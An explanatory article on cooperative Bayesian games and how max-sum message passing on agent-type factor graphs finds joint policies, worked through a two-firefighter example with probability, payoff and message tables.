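# Max-sum message passing for cooperative decisions under private information

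## What is a cooperative decision under private information, and why is it hard?

In a cooperative decision under private information, several agents want the same outcome, each must choose an action, and each knows something the others do not. The agents may be people, robots, sensors or computer programs. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the classical theory of such groups, which they called teams, and set it out in *The Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Radner's entry on teams in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (2018) describes the members as having "common interests and beliefs" while controlling different decisions and possibly holding different information. Computer scientists usually call the one-shot version of the problem a cooperative (or collaborative) Bayesian game. One way to find good solutions to it is max-sum, which passes numerical messages around a graph.

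### The model

A cooperative Bayesian game has n agents, each with a set of possible actions and a set of possible types. An agent's type is the private information it holds when it acts, such as a sensor reading. A joint type θ lists one type for each agent and has probability Pr(θ). A joint action a lists one action for each agent. All the agents share the same payoff u(θ, a), which may depend on everyone's type and action.

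The agents play once. A joint type is drawn at random, each agent learns its own type, all agents act simultaneously, and the team receives the payoff. Every agent knows the probabilities and the payoff function in advance, so the only thing it doesn't know is the other agents' types.

An agent in this position needs a rule and not just an action. Its policy βᵢ gives one action for each type it might turn out to have, and a joint policy β collects one policy per agent. The value of a joint policy is its expected payoff:

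V(β) = Σ_θ Pr(θ) u(θ, β(θ))

Here β(θ) is the joint action that results when each agent applies its own policy to its own type. The value is the sum, over all joint types, of the payoff of the resulting joint action times the probability of the joint type. Each product is the contribution of that joint type. Solving the game means finding the joint policy with the highest value. The definition of β(θ) makes this difficult, because an agent must take the same action at every joint type in which its own type is the same.

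### Two firefighters and three houses

*Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan, 2011) gives a small example with two firefighters, agents 1 and 2, and three houses in a row. House 2 is on fire, and both agents know it. The fire may have spread to house 1, to house 3, or to both. Agent 1 can fight the fire at house 1 or house 2, and agent 2 can fight it at house 2 or house 3. Agent 1 observes house 1 and agent 2 observes house 3, both from a distance. Each observation is correct 90% of the time, independently of the other. An agent's type is its observation, either flames (F) or no flames (N).

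The next table gives the probability that each state and each pair of sightings occur together, with agent 1's sighting written first. Each entry is the prior probability of the state times the probability of those two sightings in that state. No neighbour is on fire with probability 0.70, and in that state both agents see flames with probability 0.01, so the entry is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. The bottom row gives the prior probability of each state, and the last column gives the probability of each joint type.

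| Sightings | No neighbour on fire | Only house 1 on fire | Only house 3 on fire | Both on fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, F | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.0135 | 0.0405 | 0.07 |
| F, N | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.0015 | 0.0045 | 0.15 |
| N, F | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.1215 | 0.0045 | 0.19 |
| N, N | 0.567 | 0.009 | 0.0135 | 0.0005 | 0.59 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |

A firefighter working alone at a burning house earns the team 2. Two at the same burning house earn 3 between them, and effort at a house that is not burning earns nothing. That gives these payoffs, where H1, H2 and H3 are the houses and agent 1's choice comes first:

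| Joint action | No neighbour on fire | Only house 1 on fire | Only house 3 on fire | Both on fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| H1, H3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| H2, H2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| H2, H3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Neither agent observes the state, so the payoff of a joint action at a given joint type is an average over the states, weighted by how likely each one is given the two sightings. Take the case where both agents see flames and go to houses 1 and 3. The four states account for 0.007, 0.009, 0.0135 and 0.0405 of the total probability of 0.07, and the payoffs are 0, 2, 2 and 4, which average to 2.957. The same calculation for every case gives:

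| Joint type | Probability | H1, H2 | H1, H3 | H2, H2 | H2, H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, F | 0.07 | 3.414 | 2.957 | 3 | 3.543 |
| F, N | 0.15 | 3.140 | 1.220 | 3 | 2.080 |
| N, F | 0.19 | 2.058 | 1.384 | 3 | 3.326 |
| N, N | 0.59 | 2.032 | 0.080 | 3 | 2.047 |

Each agent has two types and two actions, hence four policies, and the pair has sixteen joint policies. Their values are:

| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | Always H2 | H3 if flames, else H2 | H2 if flames, else H3 | Always H3 |
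|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always H2 | 3.00 | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
| H1 if flames, else H2 | 3.05 | 3.08 | 2.20 | 2.23 |
| H2 if flames, else H1 | 2.25 | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Always H1 | 2.30 | 2.14 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

In the best joint policy, which is worth 3.10, agent 2 goes to house 3 if it sees flames there, while agent 1 stays at house 2 whatever it sees. The policy in which both agents act on what they see, which might seem natural, is worth 3.08.

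Suppose one firefighter is sure to stay at house 2. If the other leaves for a neighbouring house, the payoff rises from 3 to 4 when that house is burning and falls from 3 to 2 when it is not, so leaving is better if the chance of fire there exceeds one half. After seeing flames, agent 1 should put that chance at about 0.61 and agent 2 at about 0.69. Compared with both always staying, the expected payoff would rise by 0.05 if only agent 1 left on seeing flames, and by 0.10 if only agent 2 did. But if both follow this rule, then with probability 0.07 both see flames and leave, house 2 has nobody, and the team loses a further 1. So if agent 2 already leaves on seeing flames, agent 1 would gain 0.05 and lose 0.07 by doing the same. House 1 is the less likely of the two neighbouring houses to catch fire, so agent 1 is the one who stays.

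### Why the best joint policy is deterministic, and an equilibrium

The table leaves out policies that choose at random, and nothing is lost by that. When agents randomise, they end up playing one deterministic joint policy or another, with certain probabilities, so the value of the randomised version is an average of deterministic values. An average cannot exceed its largest member. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) contains a proof along these lines for decisions over many steps, and the one-shot game is the simplest case of it. (In games between rivals, randomising can help because it keeps an opponent guessing. A team has no opponent.)

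The best joint policy is also a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent, whatever its type, can raise its own expected payoff by changing its action while the others keep to their policies. If an agent could, the change would produce a joint policy of higher value, because the agent's payoff is the team's payoff, and this is impossible. The equilibrium is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other equilibrium gives some agent more without giving another less. Since all agents receive the same payoff, an equilibrium that was better for one would be better for all, and its value would exceed the maximum. Both results depend on the shared payoff. When agents have different payoffs, there is in general no single best joint policy, only equilibria, a contrast that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) also draws.

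The converse does not hold. Suppose two people want to meet but cannot call each other. Meeting at the station is worth 2 to both, meeting at the park is worth 1, and missing each other is worth 0. If both plan to go to the park, neither gains by switching alone, so the plan is an equilibrium with half the attainable payoff. *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures* (Baruah, Teli and Kulkarni, 2026) explains that team theorists call such a joint policy person-by-person optimal and reserve "team optimal" for the true maximum. The firefighting game has only one equilibrium, because 3.10 is the only entry in the table that is the largest in both its row and its column. Larger games can have very many equilibria, and a method that improves one agent's policy at a time can stop at a poor one.

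### Planning first, acting in silence

The model separates planning from run time. Before any agent has a type, a planner who knows the probabilities and payoffs computes the joint policy and gives each agent its part. At run time, each agent looks up the action for its type and sends nothing to the others. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe Marschak and Radner's teams the same way, with a central authority that formulates the strategies and members who then observe and act. Oliehoek and colleagues also assume a central planning phase, which they consider reasonable because they are designing the whole team. If two meeting places are equally good, the planner breaks the tie by picking one and telling both people.

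Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2012) argue in *Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games* that agents often can't rely on sharing their private information before they act, because communication is often unreliable and short of bandwidth. If the agents can pool their types quickly and in full, the problem becomes an ordinary decision with shared information. The team picks the joint action with the highest payoff for each joint type, and the choice for one joint type doesn't constrain the choice for another. In the firefighting game, the pooled team would send agent 1 to house 1 only when agent 1 alone saw flames, and its value would be 3.121.

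Pooling information can never lower the best attainable value, since agents can always ignore what they hear. How much it adds depends on the game. It adds 0.021 for the firefighters but much more in the CHSH game, a two-player puzzle from quantum physics that Baruah and colleagues analyse as a team problem. Each player receives a random bit and answers with a bit, and the pair wins if the answers differ exactly when both received a 1. The players could always win if they compared the bits they received, but without doing so they win at most 75% of the time. Measurements on a shared entangled quantum state raise that limit to about 85%, but the standard model does not include this resource.

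Even agents that are free to talk may not pool all their information. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave teams of language models problems in law, finance, medicine and software, split the decisive facts among the members and let them exchange messages. Across eight models and twelve source collections, the teams' success rate averaged 22.9 percentage points below that of a single model with all the facts. Working as a team also changes how the final decision is made, so poor sharing may not explain the whole gap. Still, a value computed for fully pooled types is best read as an upper limit on what the team can achieve.

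### How the difficulty grows

With |A| actions and |Θ| types per agent, one agent has |A|^|Θ| policies, and n agents have |A|^(n|Θ|) joint policies. Five agents with three actions and three types each have 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 joint policies. Adding a sixth agent raises this to about 387 million, while giving each of the original five a fourth type raises it to about 3.5 billion. Evaluating a joint policy also requires a sum over joint types, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents. If the five agents pooled their information, the game would have 243 joint types and 243 joint actions, and a planner could solve it by scanning 59,049 payoffs.

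A large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. A computer can sort a hundred names almost instantly, even though they have an astronomical number of orderings. Stronger evidence of hardness comes from Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), who proved in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* that the team decision problem, a cooperative Bayesian game with costs in place of payoffs, is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and finding one would also give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

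Tsitsiklis and Athans's result holds for two agents with two actions each, even if every cost is 0 or 1. The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, which is to find the truth values that satisfy as many conditions as possible when each condition involves a pair of true-or-false variables. A policy for an agent with two actions is just one true-or-false value for each of its types. They chose probabilities and costs so that the best pair of policies would give the best solution to the original problem. The difficulty can therefore come entirely from the number of types, even in a team of two.

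The problem can be hard even without averaging over chance, when we ask only whether some joint policy succeeds at every joint type. A polynomial algorithm answers this question for two agents with two actions each. Christos Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1982 that the question becomes NP-complete, as hard as any problem in the class NP, once one of the agents has a third action. Tsitsiklis and Athans showed that it is also NP-complete for three agents with two actions each. If the agents pool their types, the question is trivial in all these cases.

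Some team problems are easier to solve. Radner proved in 1962 that under suitable convexity conditions a person-by-person optimal joint policy is also team optimal, so finding any equilibrium solves the problem. When costs are quadratic and the uncertainty is Gaussian, the best policy makes each agent's action a linear function of its observation plus a constant, as *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) recounts. Choices from a finite list, such as which house to go to, lack that convexity. Tsitsiklis and Athans write that there is no simple test of whether a person-by-person optimum for such choices is the team optimum, and they identify this as the real source of the difficulty.

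NP-hardness describes the worst case, and they granted that average performance may matter more in practice. They took their results as a reason to look for approximate algorithms and for special cases with more structure. They also suggested letting agents exchange messages they do not strictly need, which the model without communication rules out, because the extra messages could greatly reduce the computation needed to make good decisions.

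## How is the problem turned into a graph of payoffs and choices?

Tsitsiklis and Athans advised looking for special cases with more structure, and many team problems have such structure. A joint policy consists of many choices, one action for each type of each agent. Its value is a sum of many terms, each of which may depend on only a few of those choices. A factor graph shows which terms depend on which choices, and max-sum passes messages along its edges.

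### Factor graphs

The function f(x, y, z) = g(x, y) + h(y, z) is a sum of two terms. Its factor graph has a node for each variable and one for each term, and the terms are called factors. An edge joins each factor to every variable it depends on, so g has edges to x and y, and h has edges to y and z. Edges never join two variables or two factors.

If each variable has ten possible values, a table of f has 1,000 entries, while g and h need only 100 each. The graph also shows which choices we can make separately. Once y is fixed, the best x depends only on g and the best z only on h, so we don't need to try combinations of x and z. Exact and approximate methods for maximising such sums both save work this way.

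To put a cooperative Bayesian game in this form, we must choose the variables and factors. The payoff can be split by groups of agents, by joint types, or by both, and the resulting graphs differ greatly in size.

### Splitting the payoff by groups of agents

Oliehoek and colleagues extend the firefighting example to three agents and four houses in a row. Agent 1 can go to house 1 or 2, agent 2 to house 2 or 3, and agent 3 to house 3 or 4. The team payoff is a sum of four terms, one per house, and each term depends only on the agents who can reach that house. Only agent 1 can reach house 1, so we can add its term to the term for house 2, which already depends on agents 1 and 2, without enlarging any table. We can likewise add the term for house 4 to the term for house 3. This leaves two local payoff functions, u¹ for agents 1 and 2 and u² for agents 2 and 3.

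A game has agent independence when its payoff splits like this into local payoff functions that each involve few agents:

u(θ, a) = Σ_e u^e(θ_e, a_e)

Here e indexes the local payoff functions, and θ_e and a_e are the types and actions of the agents in the scope of u^e.

An agent outside a local payoff function's scope may still have relevant information. If fire spreads between neighbours, agent 3 seeing a fire could be evidence of one at house 2. The local payoff function for house 2 averages over what agent 3 might have seen. This doesn't change the value of any joint policy, because agents 1 and 2 must act without knowing what agent 3 saw.

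Putting the sum into the formula for the value gives:

V(β) = Σ_θ Pr(θ) Σ_e u^e(θ_e, β_e(θ_e)) = Σ_e Σ_θ_e Pr(θ_e) u^e(θ_e, β_e(θ_e))

where β_e contains the policies of the agents in the scope. The second step groups together all the joint types that agree on θ_e. They all give u^e the same value, and their probabilities add up to Pr(θ_e), the probability of the local joint type θ_e. For each e, the inner sum depends only on the policies of the agents in that scope.

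The agent graph has one variable per agent, whose possible values are that agent's policies, and one factor per local payoff function. For the three firefighters, it is a chain with agent 2 in the middle. The difficulty is that an agent can have many policies, so its variable can have many values.

### Splitting the value by joint types

In any one play of the game, each agent has only one type. The action agent 1 has planned for seeing flames therefore makes no difference when agent 1 sees none. The contribution of a joint type captures this:

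C_θ(a) = Pr(θ) u(θ, a)

V(β) = Σ_θ C_θ(β(θ))

Each contribution depends only on the actions chosen for the types that make up θ. For the two-firefighter game, multiplying each payoff by the probability of its joint type gives these contributions:

| Joint type | H1, H2 | H1, H3 | H2, H2 | H2, H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, F | 0.239 | 0.207 | 0.210 | 0.248 |
| F, N | 0.471 | 0.183 | 0.450 | 0.312 |
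| N, F | 0.391 | 0.263 | 0.570 | 0.632 |
| N, N | 1.199 | 0.047 | 1.770 | 1.208 |

The best joint policy, in which only agent 2 acts on seeing flames, has value 0.248 + 0.450 + 0.632 + 1.770 = 3.100. If agent 1 also goes to house 1 on seeing flames, only the two rows in which it sees flames can change. The contribution of F, F falls from 0.248 to 0.207, that of F, N rises from 0.450 to 0.471, and the total falls to 3.080.

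Oliehoek and colleagues call this property type independence. The name can mislead, because the types need not be statistically independent. In the firefighting game, agent 1 sees flames with probability 0.22 and agent 2 with probability 0.26. If these sightings were independent, both agents would see flames with probability 0.057, but the actual probability is 0.07. Every cooperative Bayesian game has type independence because the value is an average over joint types, whereas only some games have agent independence.

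The joint-type graph has one variable for each type of each agent, whose possible values are the agent's actions, and one factor for each joint type. In the firefighting game, the graph has four variables and four factors, and each factor is a row of the table above. Textbooks have long treated each pair of an agent and a type as a separate player, but Oliehoek and colleagues point out that this conversion turns the payoff into a single function of all the players' actions. The joint-type graph preserves the payoff's structure by keeping each joint type's contribution separate.

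However, this graph does not reduce the difficulty of handling many agents, because it has a factor for every joint type and each factor depends on an action of every agent.

### Splitting by both

The agent-type graph applies both splits. For a local payoff function u^e and a local joint type θ_e, the local contribution is

C^e_θ_e(a_e) = Pr(θ_e) u^e(θ_e, a_e)

and the formula derived above for the agent graph becomes

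V(β) = Σ_e Σ_θ_e C^e_θ_e(β_e(θ_e))

The variables are the same as in the joint-type graph: each one is the action an agent takes for one of its types. There is one factor for each local contribution. An edge joins a variable to a factor when the variable's agent is in the scope of u^e and θ_e contains the variable's type.

The three firefighters have two types each, which gives six variables. There are eight factors, four for each local payoff function. The variable for agent 1's action on seeing flames has edges to two factors, one for each type agent 2 might have. The variable for agent 2's action on seeing flames has edges to four, because agent 2 takes part in both local payoff functions.

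### How large the three graphs are

Write A for the number of actions and T for the number of types per agent, n for the number of agents, ρ for the number of local payoff functions and k for the largest scope size. The sizes below, which follow a comparison by Oliehoek and colleagues, are upper limits when scopes differ in size:

| Graph | Factors | Entries per factor | Variables | Values per variable |
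|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent graph | ρ | A^(kT) | n | A^T |
| Joint-type graph | T^n | A^n | nT | A |
| Agent-type graph | ρT^k | A^k | nT | A |

The exponent contains T in the agent graph and n in the joint-type graph. In the agent-type graph, the only exponent is k, which is small when each local payoff function involves few agents.

Two linked firefighters each observe two houses and can go to any of four. Each house shows flames or no flames, so each agent has four types and 4⁴ = 256 policies. The agent graph has a single factor with 256 × 256 = 65,536 entries, one for each joint policy. The agent-type graph has eight variables with four values each and 16 factors with 16 entries each, for 256 entries in total. With a fifth type per agent, the agent graph would grow to 1,048,576 entries and the agent-type graph to 400.

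With only two agents who share one local payoff function, the joint-type graph and the agent-type graph are the same. They separate as the team grows. For ten agents in a row, each linked to the next, with four actions and four types:

| Graph | Factors | Entries per factor | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent graph | 9 | 65,536 | 589,824 |
| Joint-type graph | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |
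| Agent-type graph | 144 | 16 | 2,304 |

The agent-type graph has fewer entries than the agent graph only when there are enough types. In the original two-firefighter game, the agent graph has one factor of 16 entries and the agent-type graph has four factors of 4, so both total 16.

The agent-type graph also has many more edges per variable. If an agent takes part in at most ρ* local payoff functions, each of its action variables can touch up to ρ*T^(k−1) factors. (Oliehoek and colleagues leave out ρ* in their comparison of the graphs but include it when they derive the running time.)

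### The price is cycles

A cycle is a path along the edges that returns to its starting point without using any edge twice. For two linked agents, the agent graph has no cycles because it consists of one factor and two variables, but the agent-type graph usually has many.

The graph for the firefighting game has exactly one cycle, which passes through all four choices in the game. From agent 1's action on seeing flames, the factor for F, F leads to agent 2's action on seeing flames. The factor for N, F leads from there to agent 1's action on seeing no flames. The factor for N, N then leads to agent 2's action on seeing no flames, and the factor for F, N leads back to the start.

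If one of the four joint types were impossible, its contribution would be zero whatever the agents did, and we could delete its factor. The remaining three factors would join the four choices in a line, which is a tree (a connected graph without cycles). For example, if both agents saw perfectly and the fire could spread to at most one neighbouring house, the joint type in which both see flames would be impossible.

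For larger games, a useful measure is the number of independent cycles, which is the smallest number of edges whose removal leaves no cycle. In a connected graph it equals the number of edges minus the number of nodes plus one. Two linked agents with T types each have 2T variables and T² factors, and each factor has two edges, so the number is

2T² − (2T + T²) + 1 = (T − 1)²

The graph has 9 independent cycles with four types per agent and 361 with twenty. Each impossible joint type removes one independent cycle, as long as the graph stays connected. In the four-type case, nine of the sixteen joint types would have to be impossible for the graph to become a tree.

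Splitting a team's policies by type creates cycles even when its agent graph is a tree. The agent graph of the three firefighters in a row is a chain, but their agent-type graph has three independent cycles. Each linked pair of agents forms one, and the third runs through both pairs, because agent 2's two action variables are connected through agent 1's variables and also through agent 3's. The agent-type graph for the row of ten agents with four types each has 105 independent cycles.

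Message passing is guaranteed to find the best assignment on a tree, but not on a graph with cycles. The problem is NP-hard even with two agents and two actions each. If each agent has twenty types, the agent graph is a tree, but its one factor has 2⁴⁰ entries, about 1.1 trillion. The agent-type graph has 400 factors of only four entries each, but it also has 361 independent cycles, so the smaller tables do not make the problem easy. Merging each agent's action variables into a single variable would remove the cycles but restore the trillion-entry table.

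### The probabilities must be available too

Every factor in the agent-type graph contains Pr(θ_e), the probability of a local joint type. We could compute it by summing the probabilities of all the joint types that contain θ_e, but for twenty agents with four types each, the full distribution has about 1.1 trillion entries, which makes the sum infeasible. Oliehoek and colleagues therefore include the local probabilities in the model and assume that the joint distribution has a compact form from which these probabilities can be computed efficiently.

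The simplest such form treats the types as independent, so Pr(θ_e) is a product of one probability per agent. A Bayesian network, which represents a distribution through the direct dependences among its variables, is more general and can express correlated observations, such as two firefighters seeing the same burning house.

Oliehoek and colleagues call compactness a minimal assumption. A distribution without any compact form takes exponentially many numbers to describe, and no algorithm can efficiently solve a problem that is too large to write down. This argument seems right, but the model needs slightly more than compactness. Computing the probability of a few variables can take very long even in a small Bayesian network, so the local probabilities must also be easy to compute. Even then, the game can be hard to solve, since the hard two-agent games also have a small table of joint types.

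### How other representations of games differ

Several other models use graphs to describe games compactly, and most of them were designed for players with different payoffs.

In a graphical game, each player has its own payoff table, which depends only on the player and its neighbours in a graph. Kearns, Littman and Singh (2013) define the model in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*, a paper first presented in 2001. These tables can be much smaller than full payoff tables. In *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, Blum, Shelton and Koller (2011) give the example of agents along a road, each with three actions. Each agent's payoff depends on at most four agents, including itself, so its table has at most 81 entries, whereas a full table for twenty agents would have about 3.5 billion.

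This does not help a team directly, because the agents share one payoff that depends on all of them. We could give each agent its own payoff by adding up the local payoff functions it takes part in, but the resulting table can be exponentially larger. Suppose one agent is linked to ten others by separate two-agent payoff functions, and every agent has four actions. Ignoring types, the ten tables have 160 entries in total, while the combined table for the central agent has 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million. Kearns and colleagues also have a different goal. They pass tables along a tree much as max-sum passes messages, but their tables mark which strategies can be part of an equilibrium, not which are best for a team.

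Multi-agent influence diagrams extend Bayesian networks with nodes for decisions and payoffs. They can describe games with several rounds and conflicting interests, which a one-shot team model can't. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, call one decision strategically relevant to another if choosing the best rule for the second requires considering the rule for the first. They use this relation to break a large game into smaller games that can be solved in sequence. In a cooperative Bayesian game whose agents are all linked, directly or through others, every decision is relevant to every other through some chain, so the game can't be divided this way. Oliehoek and colleagues conclude that in that case the method amounts to trying all joint policies.

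Influence diagrams cannot, in general, represent agents who hold different beliefs about which game they are playing (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*). Cooperative Bayesian games avoid this problem by assuming that all agents know the same probabilities and payoffs.

In an action-graph game, the graph's nodes are actions instead of players. According to *Action-Graph Games* (Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat), these games can compactly express anonymity, where a payoff depends on how many players choose an action and not on who they are, and context-specific independence, where one player's choice affects another's payoff only if certain actions are taken. *Bayesian Action-Graph Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) extends the model to private information and shows that it can represent any Bayesian game.

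The factor graph does not capture all the structure in the payoffs of the larger firefighting problem that Oliehoek and colleagues use as a test. In that problem, the payoff at a house depends on how fierce the fire is and how many agents fight it. If six agents with four actions each can reach one house, each factor for that house has 4⁶ = 4,096 entries. For a given local joint type, those entries contain at most seven different values, one for each number of agents from zero to six.

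## How does max-sum compute a joint policy?

In the agent-type graph, finding the best joint policy means choosing one action per variable to maximize the sum of the factors. Max-sum searches for these actions by repeatedly passing short lists of numbers between neighbouring nodes. At the end, we read one action off each variable.

### Origin and names

Judea Pearl proposed the method in 1988, under the name belief revision, to find the most probable joint state of all the variables in a Bayesian network. It is closely related to belief propagation, his earlier algorithm for finding the probability of each value of each variable separately. Belief revision takes the maximum over the values of the other variables instead of summing over them.

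The probability of a joint state is a product of local terms, so many authors call the method max-product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which state is best, and this gives max-sum, also called max-plus. Min-sum is the same algorithm applied to costs. A team's payoff is already a sum of local terms, so it needs no logarithms.

Kok and Vlassis (2006) brought the method to teams of agents in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*. They observed that finding the most probable state of a network and finding a team's best joint action are the same mathematical task, since both maximise a function that splits into local terms. Farinelli, Rogers and colleagues (2008) adapted the method to small wireless sensors in *Decentralised Coordination of Low-Power Embedded Devices Using the Max-Sum Algorithm*. They presented message passing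 as new to multi-agent coordination, although Kok and Vlassis had already used it there. The agents in both papers had no private information. Oliehoek and colleagues added it by running the algorithm on the agent-type graph.

### The two kinds of message

Each edge of the graph joins a variable x to a factor f and carries a message in each direction. Each message is a list with one number for each action x can take. In the formulas below, a is an action of x, and C_f is the factor's table of local contributions.

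The message from a variable to a factor adds up what the variable has received from its other factors:

q_{x→f}(a) = Σ_{g ≠ f} r_{g→x}(a)

Here g runs over the factors that touch x, leaving out f.

The message from a factor to a variable takes more work. For each action a, we look for the actions of the factor's other variables that do best, counting both the factor's own contribution and the messages those variables have sent:

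r_{f→x}(a) = max [ C_f(a, a_others) + Σ_{y ≠ x} q_{y→f}(a_y) ]

The maximum is over a_others, the actions of the other variables y that f depends on.

Both formulas leave out whatever came from the node that will receive the message, so that no value returns directly to its source and is counted twice. On a tree, this is enough to prevent double counting. Cutting any edge splits the tree into two parts, and once the messages have stopped changing, the message along that edge gives, for each action of x, the highest total that the factors on the sender's side can reach. On a graph with cycles, a value can still return to its source by a longer route.

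When every factor joins exactly two variables, one kind of message is enough. Kok and Vlassis combine the two message formulas so that each agent sends its messages directly to its neighbours. They also point out that a factor with more variables can be replaced by an extra agent that chooses a joint action for all of them, though the number of actions available to that agent grows exponentially with the number of variables.

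Messages are short because each concerns a single variable. The sum over y in the second formula scores each of the other variables separately, as though the rest of the graph did not connect them. That assumption can be wrong in a graph with cycles, where two variables in the same factor may also be connected by another path.

### Reading off a policy

The belief of a variable is the sum of all the messages that reach it:

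b_x(a) = Σ_f r_{f→x}(a)

In the decoding step, we choose the action with the highest belief for each variable. Each variable stands for one type of one agent, so these choices form a complete joint policy.

If two people can meet at either of two equally good places, each person's belief is tied between the two, and breaking the ties separately may send the people to different places. To prevent this, Kok and Vlassis describe fixing the choices one after another, each based on the choices already made. Farinelli and colleagues avoid ties from the start by adding a very small preference among the options to each agent's payoff.

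### The firefighting game by hand

The two-firefighter game has four variables. 1F and 1N are agent 1's actions on seeing flames and on seeing none, and 2F and 2N are the same for agent 2. The four factors FF, FN, NF and NN are the rows of the table of contributions, where the first letter gives agent 1's observation and the second gives agent 2's. Each agent can stay at house 2 or leave for the neighbouring house that it observes.

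All messages start at zero, and we update them all at once. In the first iteration, each factor takes the best entry for each action. If agent 1 leaves on seeing flames, the best entry in the FF row is 0.239, with agent 2 staying. If agent 1 stays, the best entry is 0.248, with agent 2 leaving. These two values are the message from FF to 1F.

Only the difference between the two numbers affects any decision, so we can record each message as a single gap, the number for leaving minus the number for staying. The gap here is −0.009, slightly in favour of staying. These are the gaps of all the factors' messages over three iterations:

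| Message | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF to 1F | −0.009 | −0.041 | −0.041 |
| FN to 1F | +0.021 | +0.021 | +0.021 |
| FF to 2F | +0.009 | −0.012 | −0.012 |
| NF to 2F | +0.062 | +0.062 | +0.062 |
| NF to 1N | −0.241 | −0.250 | −0.229 |
| NN to 1N | −0.571 | −0.571 | −0.571 |
| FN to 2N | −0.159 | −0.150 | −0.138 |
| NN to 2N | −0.562 | −0.562 | −0.562 |

Adding the two messages that reach each variable gives the gap in its belief. A positive gap means that the agent leaves:

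| Variable | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1F | +0.012 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| 2F | +0.071 | +0.050 | +0.050 |
| 1N | −0.812 | −0.821 | −0.800 |
| 2N | −0.721 | −0.712 | −0.700 |
| Value of decoded policy | 3.08 | 3.10 | 3.10 |

After the first iteration, both agents follow the natural-looking policy of leaving when they see flames and staying otherwise, which is worth 3.08. The error comes from the FF message to 1F. Its value for leaving, 0.239, is calculated with agent 2 staying at house 2. But agent 2 must take the same action whenever it sees flames, whatever agent 1 sees, and in the NF row it gains 0.062 by leaving.

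In the second iteration, that 0.062 reaches FF through 2F and is added to every FF entry in which agent 2 leaves. If agent 1 leaves, the best total is 0.207 + 0.062 = 0.269, which exceeds 0.239. If agent 1 stays, the best total is 0.248 + 0.062 = 0.310. The gap becomes −0.041, which outweighs the +0.021 from FN, so agent 1 stays. The decoded policy is now the best one, worth 3.10.

The third iteration changes two messages, both for choices made on seeing no flames, and a fourth changes none of the factors' messages. We can check the final belief gaps against the values of the sixteen joint policies. Forcing agent 1 to leave on seeing flames lowers the best attainable value from 3.10 to 3.08, a loss of 0.02. Forcing agent 2 to stay on seeing flames lowers it to 3.05, a loss of 0.05. Forcing agent 1 to leave on seeing no flames lowers it by 0.80, and forcing agent 2 to do so lowers it by 0.70.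 All four losses equal the sizes of the belief gaps.

The graph has a cycle, so this agreement is partly luck. The NN factor has a probability of 0.59, which favors staying so strongly that its best entry has the other agent at house 2 whatever messages arrive. Its messages therefore never change and pass no information between the two variables it connects. In effect, this cuts the cycle at NN and leaves the other three factors in a line.

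### Normalisation and damping

On a graph with cycles, the raw message values grow without limit. In the firefighting game, a trip round the cycle takes four iterations and adds one contribution from each factor, so once the run has settled, every raw message rises by 3.10 every four iterations. Growth is much faster on denser graphs. With two linked agents and four types each, every variable touches four factors and adds three incoming messages to make each outgoing one, so the values roughly triple at each iteration and would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁹ after forty. The gaps between a message's values for different actions stay small, because the gap in a factor's message cannot exceed the largest difference that the variable's action makes to that factor. A computer that keeps about sixteen significant digits would therefore lose these gaps to rounding.

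Normalisation solves this by subtracting a constant from each message. Kok and Vlassis subtract the average of the message's entries. Farinelli and colleagues choose the constant that makes the entries of each variable's message sum to zero, which is equivalent. The first message from FF to 1F, 0.239 and 0.248, would become −0.0045 and +0.0045. Subtracting the same amount from every action's entry leaves the differences between actions unchanged. However, a normalised belief no longer gives the value of a policy, so we have to calculate that value by looking up the policy's entry in every factor and adding them.

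Damping replaces each new message by a weighted average of the old and the new one:

sent message = λ × old message + (1 − λ) × newly computed message

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 there is no damping, and a larger λ makes the messages change more slowly. Messages that have stopped changing stay as they are, because old and new are then equal. With λ = ½ on the factors' messages, the firefighting run still decodes to the 3.08 policy and then to the 3.10 policy, but after two iterations the belief gap for 1F is only −0.0065, compared with −0.020 without damping. The purpose of damping is to calm runs in which messages swing back and forth.

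Oliehoek and colleagues mention damping as one way to normalise messages. Damping and normalisation are better treated separately, because the averaging in damping slows the growth of message values but does not stop it.

### Order, stopping and restarts

An iteration can update all messages in parallel, as above, or one after another, each using the latest numbers. A sequential order can be fixed or random, and it can affect the result. In the firefighting game, if we go through the four factors one at a time with FF last, its messages already reflect those from FN and NF, and a single pass finds the policy worth 3.10. If FF comes first, the first pass ends with the 3.08 policy, as the parallel version did.

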